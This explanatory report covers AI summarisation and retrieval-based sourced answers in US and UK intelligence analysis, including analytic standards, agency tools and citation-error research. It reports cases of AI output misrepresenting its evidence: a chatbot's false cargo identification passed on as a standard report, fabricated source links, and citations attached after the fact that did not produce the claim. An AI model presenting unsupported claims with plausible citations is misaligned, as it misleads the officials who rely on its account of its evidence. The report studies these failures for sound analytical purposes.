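# AI summaries and sourced answers in government intelligence analysis: effects on analysts' judgement and on accountability

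## What is an intelligence assessment, and what standards must it meet?

Intelligence analysis turns reports about foreign states, armed groups and criminals into judgements that a government can use. The reports come from agents, intercepted messages, satellite pictures, diplomats and the open press. Analysts have traditionally read them and decided what to conclude from them. Agencies now give part of that work to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. An analyst can have such a program condense several hundred reports into a page (an AI summary), or answer a question and cite the documents the answer is based on (a sourced answer).

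Either product can contain a hallucination, a statement that neither the sources nor the facts support. The harm it does depends largely on where it enters the process and what checks are made before the assessment reaches the reader. The main checks are the published standards for how analysts in the United States and the United Kingdom must handle evidence and uncertainty. These standards predate the technology, but a machine's contribution to an assessment must still meet them.

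### From a minister's question to a finished assessment

In an invented case, a trade minister asks whether a neighbouring state, Norland, will close its main border crossing before the end of December. The analyst first clarifies whether the minister means a closure to lorries or to everyone. Under the UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, analysts should refine a request with the "customer", the profession's word for the reader who asked, and keep their integrity when that customer challenges them.

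Collection comes next. A customs official in Norland tells the officer who handles him that he has seen a closure order. In an intercepted call, someone mentions a delivery of barriers. A Norland newspaper denies the story. These items are raw reporting. Each records what one source claimed or one sensor picked up, and nobody has yet decided how far to believe it. The analyst then evaluates the sources, asking how the official knows, whether he has been right before and whether he has a reason to mislead. If the caller heard about the closure from the same official, the two reports have only one original source.

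The analyst tries to answer the minister only after that. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the British prime minister and the National Security Council, compares analysis to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw. It describes assessment as understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing, together with a "so what?" for the person deciding. Senior representatives from across government, meeting as the Joint Intelligence Committee, review and endorse the more important papers before ministers receive them. The main conclusions usually appear at the top as key judgements.

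The result is finished intelligence, an evaluated and reviewed assessment written for a decision-maker. It does not recommend a policy. A former executive reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, the US president's regular intelligence report, writes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that analysis informs policymakers, who make the decisions and are free to dismiss it.

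Confusing raw reports with finished analysis can have large consequences, because a person who picks among raw reports can find support for almost anything. In *What They Want to Hear*, a 2026 opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, a former briefer to the US vice president alleges that the White House declassified selected reporting to back claims about election interference that the agencies' finished analysis would not support. Whether or not his account is right, a careless summary could have the same effect without any political motive.

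### The American directives

The US rules date from a 2004 reform law. That law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for the objectivity and tradecraft of finished intelligence, according to the office's page *Objectivity*. Analytic tradecraft means the methods analysts use to weigh sources, test explanations and express uncertainty. ODNI issued its first standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015.

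The revised Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards. Three call for relevance to the customer, clear argument and good visual material. Two more require analysts to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, and to make accurate judgements without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong. The remaining four matter most to anyone considering using AI to read the sources.

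Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The factors ODNI lists include a source's access, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and possible deception by an adversary.

They should also distinguish three kinds of statement. "The official saw a closure order" is underlying information. "Norland carries out the orders it drafts" is an assumption, a supposition that supports the argument. "Norland will probably close the crossing" is a judgement, a conclusion drawn from the other two. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. For example, if Norland often drafts orders to frighten its neighbours, the crossing could stay open even if the official is telling the truth.

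The standard on alternatives covers that possibility. Analysts should identify and assess plausible rival explanations, and name indicators that would make one explanation more likely than another. For example, a real closure would become more likely if border guards had their leave cancelled, and a bluff would become more likely if a new date were set for trade talks.

The last of the four standards covers uncertainty. Analysts must express the likelihood of an event using terms from a fixed scale, and should explain why they are uncertain. They may also state a level of confidence, but never in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers easily confuse the two.

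A companion text, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), governs citations. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly, and whenever a judgement, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on one. The note should cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. If a reader who looks up the source would not see at once why it is relevant, the analyst must explain the connection in the text. Analysts must also include a source descriptor, a short account of the source's strengths or weaknesses, where these affect a judgement. ODNI strongly encourages a summary statement on all the sources, covering which ones matter most and where they conflict.

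Directive 206 has rules for awkward cases as well. In a crisis an agency may send out a product without full sourcing, but it must reissue the product with the sourcing within 30 days. If an analyst cites something that may vanish or change, such as a web posting or a chat transcript, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year. (In 2015 the drafters presumably had chats between people in mind.)

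ODNI applies Directive 206 only to designated types of "disseminated" product, meaning work that an agency has reviewed or validated and then sent to readers outside the agency. A summary that an analyst reads while forming a judgement would not ordinarily qualify, however much it influences what she writes.

### The British standards, and two kinds of uncertainty

In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose team sits within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, is responsible for these standards. Under the Common Analytical Standards published in March 2025 (PHIA, 2025), assessments should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Many of the requirements match the American ones, such as separating information from assumptions and testing rival hypotheses. PHIA adds that a judgement should be falsifiable, so it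 should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe that allow events to prove it wrong. For example, "Tensions at the border may rise" does not meet this standard because it gives no timeframe.

"Auditable" means analysts should produce and keep a fully referenced version of each product, with notes citing the main evidence behind each judgement and evidence against it. They should also record their methods and their evaluation of competing hypotheses. PHIA emphasises keeping a complete version on file, whereas ODNI, its American counterpart in setting standards, wants sourcing in almost every version of a covered product that reaches a reader.

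The British and US governments both tie their words for likelihood to numbers. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, the Probability Yardstick, which can be compared with the US scale in Directive 203.

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
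| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

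The American and British scales are similar but not interchangeable. "Unlikely" can mean a chance of up to 45% on the American scale, but only up to about 35% on the British one. The British term "realistic possibility" has no American equivalent. Anyone who merges reports from the two countries, by hand or by machine, can therefore copy every word correctly and still change the meaning. The College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis* also presents the British yardstick to police analysts as the agreed national standard.

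Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, while confidence, as PHIA defines it, reflects how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is. British analysts rate confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Analysts might judge a closure "likely" in two papers, one based on years of good reporting and the other on a single conversation. One new report could overturn the second judgement but would probably not change the first.

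### What a single sentence carries

Suppose the analyst finally writes, "Norland is likely to close the crossing before the end of December, according to one customs official who has seen the order but whose account no other source confirms."

The source description, "customs official who has seen the order", gives the minister a reason to take the claim seriously. It also shows the limits of the official's knowledge, since he may not know whether the government means to carry out the order. The caveat that no other source confirms his account shows the minister that the judgement is fragile, and that it might be better to request more collection than to decide immediately.

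The effect of the word "likely" on a decision can be calculated. Suppose preparing another route costs £8 million and would save £10 million if the crossing closes. The preparation pays only if the chance of closure exceeds 80%. On the British scale "likely" means 55–75%, so the minister should wait. At a 65% chance, for example, the expected saving is £6.5 million, which is £1.5 million less than the cost. "Highly likely" would generally justify the money. A hurried summariser might shorten the sentence to "Norland will close the crossing before the end of December". That version reads well and could even carry a citation to a real report, but a minister who relied on it would wrongly choose to prepare the other route.

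### Whether the standards still hold, and who applies them

ODNI has made technical amendments to Directive 203 since 2015. One, which followed a memorandum of August 2022, strengthened the position of the Analytic Ombuds, an official to whom analysts can take complaints about bias or political pressure. Another requires yearly training in the standards. No replacement for either directive from 2025 or 2026 has been found. The Federation of American Scientists' index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, lists only the 2015 versions of both, but this is weak evidence on its own because the index omits the known amendments to Directive 203. An archived official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, also includes both directives, with a notice that the agencies' policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

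Later documents strengthen the case. The U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires a yearly survey of analytic objectivity and stand-alone training in how to report breaches of Directive 203 "or any successor directive". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) backs a bill that would write the directive's standards into statute. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, in autumn 2026 guidance on judging an enemy's will to fight, told its analysts to follow Directive 203.

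People who agree on the text of the standards still disagree on who should apply it. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products from the previous decade because, it said, they failed tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected the 19 from hundreds, and an internal CIA review agreed. Senator Mark Warner replied in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) that intelligence professionals should make such decisions. The former reviewer writing in The Contrarian read the three reports that the CIA released and found clear judgements, cited reporting and no policy advice. The other 16 are unpublished, so outsiders can hardly settle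 the dispute. Both sides appeal to the same standards, which leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them.

### More material than analysts can read

Analysts must draw on all relevant sources and deliver on time, but the volume of material makes it hard to do both. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes how the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, uses software for more than 90 languages to help analysts find the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that ODNI cited the rapid growth of public and commercial data when it issued a supplementary citation standard in December 2024.

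The research report *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* contends that an agency which declines to use AI risks breaching the British standard of comprehensive coverage. The argument has some merit, since information in unread reports goes unused. But an agency that covers everything and loses the source descriptions and caveats breaches other standards.

Two biases make that exchange easy to miss. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what it leaves out. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting it. It also occurs without machines, but an analyst who expects Norland to close the crossing may be slow to question a summary that supports her view.

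Faster drafting does not by itself shorten the later stages. The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and still wait hours or days for source validation, coordination with other agencies, and approval. Those stages depend on someone being able to answer for the text. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* warns that a generated paper can have the headings and the "moderate confidence" of a real assessment but no record of which source supports which sentence.

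## What do governments use AI to do in this work?

Intelligence agencies use language models to summarise reporting, answer analysts' questions, draft text and, in at least one case, write a whole report. They publish little about this, so most public knowledge comes from officials' speeches, articles by former staff and a few leaks. Almost all of it concerns the United States.

### Osiris: summaries and a chatbot

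The best-documented system is Osiris, which the CIA built for open-source intelligence, meaning material that anyone can read or buy, such as news, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it. Osiris writes annotated summaries, and analysts can ask its chatbot further questions. It runs on models from several commercial companies. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, would not name the companies or say whether the agency used such models for anything important on its classified networks.

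Mulchandani told Bajak that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty" where information comes from. He also said that because these models hallucinate, people should treat them like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but unreliable.

In the Norland case, an analyst could ask Osiris to summarise a month of local news about the border. She would probably see the newspaper's denial that a closure was coming, and could ask the chatbot whether other papers had repeated it. But she could not use Osiris to find the best evidence for a closure, the customs official's report, because that report is secret and Osiris holds only open material.

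Jennifer Ewbank, who led digital innovation at the CIA until early 2024, stresses in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that Osiris "does not produce analytic products" and only helps specialists make sense of a large volume of material. She suggests using the chatbot to question assumptions or explore alternative scenarios, which analysts are themselves expected to do under the American analytic standards.

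Osiris still appears to be in use. The Cipher Brief described it in the present tense in June 2026, as did ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, in August. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, held a conference for intelligence officials in April 2026. According to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, analysts use Osiris to assemble datasets and to spot what is missing from public disclosures. None of these accounts gives an error rate or a more recent user count.

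It is less clear who runs Osiris now. In CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), Ratcliffe said the agency had turned Ewbank's former directorate into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which has no open-source duties. He did not mention Osiris or say which office had taken over those duties.

In November 2026, Starks confirmed in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (2026) that hackers had broken into an open-source analysis system. Officials have not publicly named the system, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was Osiris. Volz, Pager and Barnes report in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that the breach did not endanger classified material but probably exposed information from other agencies as well. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an intruder who can see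 what analysts search for learns about American priorities and blind spots. A chatbot may make this problem worse, since a typed question often reveals more about what an analyst suspects than a search term does.

### Tools on secret networks

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US military, has a language model called ChatDIA. ExecutiveBiz, citing Federal News Network, reports that DIA has installed it on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a top-secret government network. SCSP lists ChatDIA among the tools that technical experts can bring to an operational command in as little as three months. Neither account explains what people use ChatDIA for, or whether it can search the agent reports and intercepts that Osiris lacks. If it can, the Norland analyst could ask one tool about both the customs official and the newspaper, but she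 would need to check that the answer distinguished between the two.

DIA also wants to automate the stage after the search. Eric Miller, its senior adviser for open-source intelligence, said in remarks quoted by ExecutiveBiz that the agency is trying to use AI to sift "tens of millions" of pieces of data. He said it then needs another automated process to get reports out, because it will be producing more of them and must send them faster. He did not say how much review each report would receive. If the agency produces more reports without adding reviewers, each report will get less of a reviewer's time.

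Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that the White House also told agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to speed up their purchases of AI. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* that by September the agency was giving its officers advanced models.

### Drafting, and checking drafts

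Ellis set out the CIA's plans at the SCSP conference on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists data processing and translation among the areas they covered, so not all of the projects were systems that write.

Ellis also said the agency would build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that this would happen within two years. Defense One reports that the co-workers would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. They would also sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to examine. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI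 agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that people would remain involved in the co-workers' tasks.

"It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That is easier to accept for editing than for key judgements. If the tool drafts "Norland is likely to close the crossing before the end of December", it has proposed an event, a probability and a date. The analyst can change all three, but she starts from the tool's answer instead of working out her own. Requiring her to record her own view before seeing the draft would make a real difference, but the published accounts of the speech do not mention such a rule.

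Checking drafts against the standards is a more modest use, and some of these checks look well suited to a machine. A program could flag a likelihood term that is not on the official scale, a sentence that combines likelihood with confidence, or a judgement with no endnote. Other standards depend on information that the draft may not contain. A program that reads only the Norland paper cannot establish whether the customs official has a grudge against his government or whether the endnote points to the most original report available, so a draft could pass an automated check even if its main source was lying.

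According to OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, the CIA wants AI to make its analysis more rigorous as well as faster. Whether it succeeds will depend partly on rules it is still working out. The Cipher Brief reports that Ellis said analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. The publication lists several open questions, including how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves and how to distinguish an AI synthesis from a human judgement. The existing directives have no category for AI-suggested sentences that an analyst has accepted.

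### The CIA's AI-generated report

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had produced an intelligence report with AI for the first time. Accounts of the AI's role differ. Defense One writes that the agency used AI "to generate" the report, while SCSP, the conference's host, calls it "AI-assisted". Semafor says that AI wrote it without human involvement, and The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous".

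These descriptions imply very different amounts of human work. An analyst might have chosen the question, selected the sources and rewritten the result for an AI-assisted report, but done none of this for an autonomous one. The published quotations from Ellis do not show which description is right. SCSP hosted the speech and Defense One had a staff member there, which is some reason to prefer their more cautious wording. Semafor's short item appeared eight days later and is inconsistent. It first states that no human was involved, then says only that this "may be" the first such report.

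The CIA has not disclosed the report's subject, its sources, the model that wrote it, who reviewed or received it, or whether it was finished intelligence. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an enthusiastic blog post by someone who heard the speech, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs agents. If that is right, the report may have been raw reporting, in which the model wrote up what a source said. Turning an officer's notes on the customs official into a standard report would be useful clerical work, but a much smaller step than judging whether Norland will close the crossing. No other account mentions the directorate, so theblog post's description may be a mistake.

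### Machine-made products that reach decision-makers

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite pictures and maps, a field that has gone further towards automation. The Cipher Brief says that software increasingly analyses full-motion video that people once had to study by hand, and that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". The article is an opinion piece and does not name the products, say how many there are or explain what "minimal" covers, so the claim is best treated as informed but unconfirmed.

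Such products may have little in common with a written assessment. Counting lorries in a picture is a narrow task, and a person can check a program's count against the image. Explaining why the lorries are there requires other sources and usually some judgement about intentions. NGA has also sought something closer to a chatbot. Bajak reports that in December 2023 it asked companies to propose a new kind of model that would extract precise information from its imagery in response to spoken or typed requests. NGA's director of innovation, Mark Munsell, said that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography".

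The Cipher Brief also describes a possible future in which a commander or ambassador questions an AI system directly and receives a validated assessment within the half hour before a meeting. It says that elements of this already exist and cites Osiris as a platform that is starting to let policymakers work this way. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, was more cautious at the SCSP conference, arguing that analysts should experiment widely without exposing policymakers to unrefined output. The dispute is partly about what "validated" can mean in 30 minutes, because someone could check the sources in advance but could review the answer only after the ambassador had asked the question.

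A case from the spring of 2026 suggests what can happen when AI output reaches a commander as an ordinary report. Four anonymous sources told CNN that US forces in the Middle East had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

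Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the analyst had used AI and stopped the operation.

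Neither the Pentagon nor the command responsible for the original intelligence has issued a statement, so the account depends on CNN's sources. If they are right, the second use of AI also mattered, because the standard format made the chatbot's false answer look like work that had gone through the usual checks. The sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. More people could soon make such errors. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026, which Hindustan Times quotes, aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification.

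### Time saved in Britain and the United States

Agencies usually justify these tools by the time they save, but they rarely publish measurements of it. An early American example is Sable Spear, a 2019 operation against illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Bajak reports that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to write summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases, saving "countless work hours", but nobody gave a number. According to the published results, the operation found twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts working alone. Those figures do not show how many of the names were correct or how long investigators spent checking them.

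British intelligence agencies have disclosed even less. Semafor mentions that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but names no system or task. The useful British numbers come from ordinary government departments, which tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word and Excel.

The Government Digital Service ran the largest of these trials, with about 20,000 officials over the last three months of 2024. Participants estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without help, or forget to subtract the time they spent correcting the output.

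The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences over the same period, mostly to volunteers. Its evaluators collected staff members' own estimates and observed people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than the others, and wrote emails very slightly faster. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive overall.

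The result for summaries is encouraging for intelligence work, because summarising is the task analysts most obviously need help with. An analyst, though, has to ask whether an author is lying or whether two documents share a hidden source, which an official summarising a policy report seldom has to do. The time an analyst saves also depends on how much she checks. Suppose a summary with 12 citations saves her 40 minutes of reading, and checking each citation against its source takes three minutes. Checking all 12 takes 36 minutes, so she saves only four. If she checks three, she saves 31 minutes but takes the other nine on trust.

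## How does a system produce an answer with sources, and where can it go wrong?

Most systems that give sourced answers use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from what the search found. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for civil rights archives and contrasts RAG with fine-tuning, which changes the model by training it further on specialist documents. RAG changes only the information the model receives with each question.

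An agency can therefore add this morning's reports to the collection without retraining any model. But the model can also draw on its original training when it writes, so an answer with citations may come partly from that training rather than from the sources it cites.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the Norland analyst's agency loads 40,000 reports into such a system. A program splits each report into passages, often no longer than a paragraph. Short passages make the search more exact, but splitting can separate a claim from the sentence that qualifies it.

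Another program turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar vectors. The program also turns the analyst's question into a vector and compares it with those of the passages. If every vector has a length of 1, the similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two.

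Suppose the question "Will Norland close the border crossing?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and a passage reading "The ministry has drafted an order to shut the northern gate" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The passage's score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A passage about trade talks, at (1, 0), scores 0.80, and one about the wheat harvest, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. The passage about the draft order ranks first even though it shares no important word with the question.

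Keyword search, the older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It would probably miss the passage about the northern gate, but it works well for names and serial numbers, so many systems use both methods. Neither method's score measures whether a passage is true. "Norland will close the crossing" and "Norland will not close the crossing" would both rank highly because they are about the same thing.

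The system then sends the top passages to the model with the question and some instructions. For example, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and put the page title at the start of each. For each question, a keyword search picked 30 chunks, a second program re-ranked them, and the top five went to Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for such tasks. The model had about 500 tokens of source text to work from, less than a page.

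Finally, the system writes the answer and adds citations. In many systems, the model writes the citation markers as it goes, predicting "[2]" just as it predicts any other text. Other systems draft the whole answer first and then look for passages to attach to it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets and found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer the citations cover and how often they are correct. Under both approaches, the quality of the search mattered most.

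### Systems that search repeatedly

Newer "deep research" systems run this process many times. One program might divide the minister's question into smaller ones, such as whether Norland has closed the crossing before and whether anyone is moving barriers. Other programs search for each answer, take notes and search again if they find gaps. A final program combines the notes into a report.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people pass it on. They studied three leading open-source systems that divide the work among several agents. A "searcher" condenses what it finds, a "researcher" writes notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The team checked sentences from each agent against the material that agent had received, which let them trace an error to the stage where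 it began.

Agents that summarized one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the items checked. The researcher agent in Nvidia's AI-Q system, which combined several sources, made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, mostly claims that its own input did not support. It also ran on a small model, which may partly explain why it did badly. Still, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, usually because it left out or mishandled a citation.

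In another of the systems, MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited the system's own notes instead of the source documents, which would not satisfy the American sourcing directive.

More searching can make the answer less reliable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) let two models make from 2 to 150 tool calls, such as web searches, before answering. As the number of calls rose, the share of citations that supported the facts attached to them fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on the right topic. The team, from the consultancy PwC, used a language model to judge the citations and calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the drop for GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

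### Where each error enters

A search can miss the decisive document. Suppose a border guard reports that the commander of Post 7 has cancelled all leave. Post 7 is the official name of the main crossing, but the report never uses the word "crossing", so it ranks 31st, too low for the model to receive it. The answer reads just as smoothly without it. The same happens if the collection does not hold the report, as Osiris does not hold secret material.

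Ranking can also bring up an old report as if it were current. A five-year-old cable headed "Norland to close main crossing in December" matches the question almost perfectly. The analyst may mistake a past dispute for this week's news unless the system filters by date, or the passage includes the date and the model repeats it.

Caveats and denials can be lost when the system splits a document into passages or when the model summarises them. Suppose the customs official's report reads "I saw the closure order. It was a draft, and the minister had not signed it". If the system splits the report between these sentences, the search may find only the first. Even if the model receives both, it may shorten them to "an official has seen the closure order". *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research systems should link each key claim to specific evidence in a way that exposes contradictions.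 In the Norland case, such a link would show the newspaper's denial beside the official's claim.

The model may merge two events when it writes the answer. Suppose Norland closed a small southern crossing to all traffic in March and now plans to restrict lorries at its main crossing. The model could have an accurate report of each event and still write that Norland plans to close the main crossing to all traffic.

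The system can also get citations wrong. It may cite "customs report 4471" when the collection has no report with that number. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of those pages probably never existed, although the archive does not hold every real page.

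A claim can be true even if its source is invented. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report that correctly gave the price of a company takeover as $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed. An analyst who finds that a cited source does not exist should look for a real one before deleting the sentence.

A real source that does not support the claim is harder to notice. The answer might say that Norland's order takes effect on 20 December and cite the official's report, which gives no date. In a real example from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a machine-written report claimed that Britain's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the government's own page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. The link works, the publisher is authoritative and the page is about the right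 investigation, so a quick look would probably not reveal the mistake.

### Citations that did not produce the answer

A model can cite a source that supports its claim without having used that source to make the claim. Suppose the model's training data contained many articles about Norland closing its border in winter. The model might answer "likely to close" because of those articles, then cite the customs official's report because it happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also helped to produce the statement.

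To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+ answer questions with citations. They added short phrases from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of documents that the model had not cited for those phrases, then asked the questions again. A phrase with no context is not evidence, so a model that used its sources properly should have ignored it.

When the team added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where it repeated the original statement. When they added it to an uncited document on the right subject, the figure was 57%. The experiment measured how often one model cited doctored documents, not what share of its ordinary citations were added after it had already formed a statement, so the abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too broad. The results do show that matching words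 can be enough to get a document cited.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran it twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of Uganda. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Those values apparently recorded whether the name had also appeared in the document. The values at the answer mattered less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model's process for citing can run alongside its process for answering.

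Strengthening the parts of the model that promoted citing restored more than 90% of the missing citations in one test and had almost no effect on whether the answers were right. A developer could therefore make this model cite more often without improving its answers. The model is small and the main tests used questions about single facts, so larger systems may behave differently.

A model may cite a source that supports its claim even though it would have written the same thing without that source. This matters little to a reader checking a single fact, but more to an analyst weighing evidence, because she may treat the official's report as the reason for the answer. She can test whether the answer depends on the report by removing it and asking again. If the answer is still "likely to close" and no other passage supports it, the model is probably relying on its training.

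### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually score citations on recall and precision. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used both measures to audit four commercial products.

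Suppose an answer has 10 statements and 12 citations. If the citations fully support 7 of the statements, recall is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70. If 9 of the citations support their statements, precision is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. Some researchers combine recall and precision in an F1 score, which is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, or about 0.72 here.

A system needs to do well on both precision and recall. If it attached every report in the collection to every sentence, it could have high recall but very low precision. If it cited one of ten statements correctly and left the other nine uncited, its precision would be 1.00 and its recall 0.10.

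Liu and colleagues also count a statement as supported, and its citations as correct, when each source supports part of the statement and together they support all of it. For example, the sentence "Norland has drafted an order and bought barriers" might cite the official for the order and an intercept for the barriers.

An answer can score perfectly on both measures and still be false. For example, an answer might read, "Norland has drafted a closure order [1]. The order takes effect on 20 December [1]. A contractor has delivered barriers to the crossing [2]." Report 1 gives the order and the date, and report 2 describes the delivery. The reports fully support all three statements and all three citations are good, so recall and precision are both 1.00. But if the official invented the order, the first two statements are false. As Liu and colleagues write, "verifiability is not *factuality*".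 The measures only test whether the reports support the answer, not whether the reports are true.

Suppose the official told the truth, but a later report says the minister withdrew the order. If the answer omits that report, its sentences can all be accurate and its scores stay at 1.00, but the minister who reads it will believe that the crossing will close. The word "recall" may mislead here, because in document search it means the share of relevant documents found, whereas citation recall counts only the statements already in the answer. To measure omissions, someone has to work out separately what a good answer should contain.

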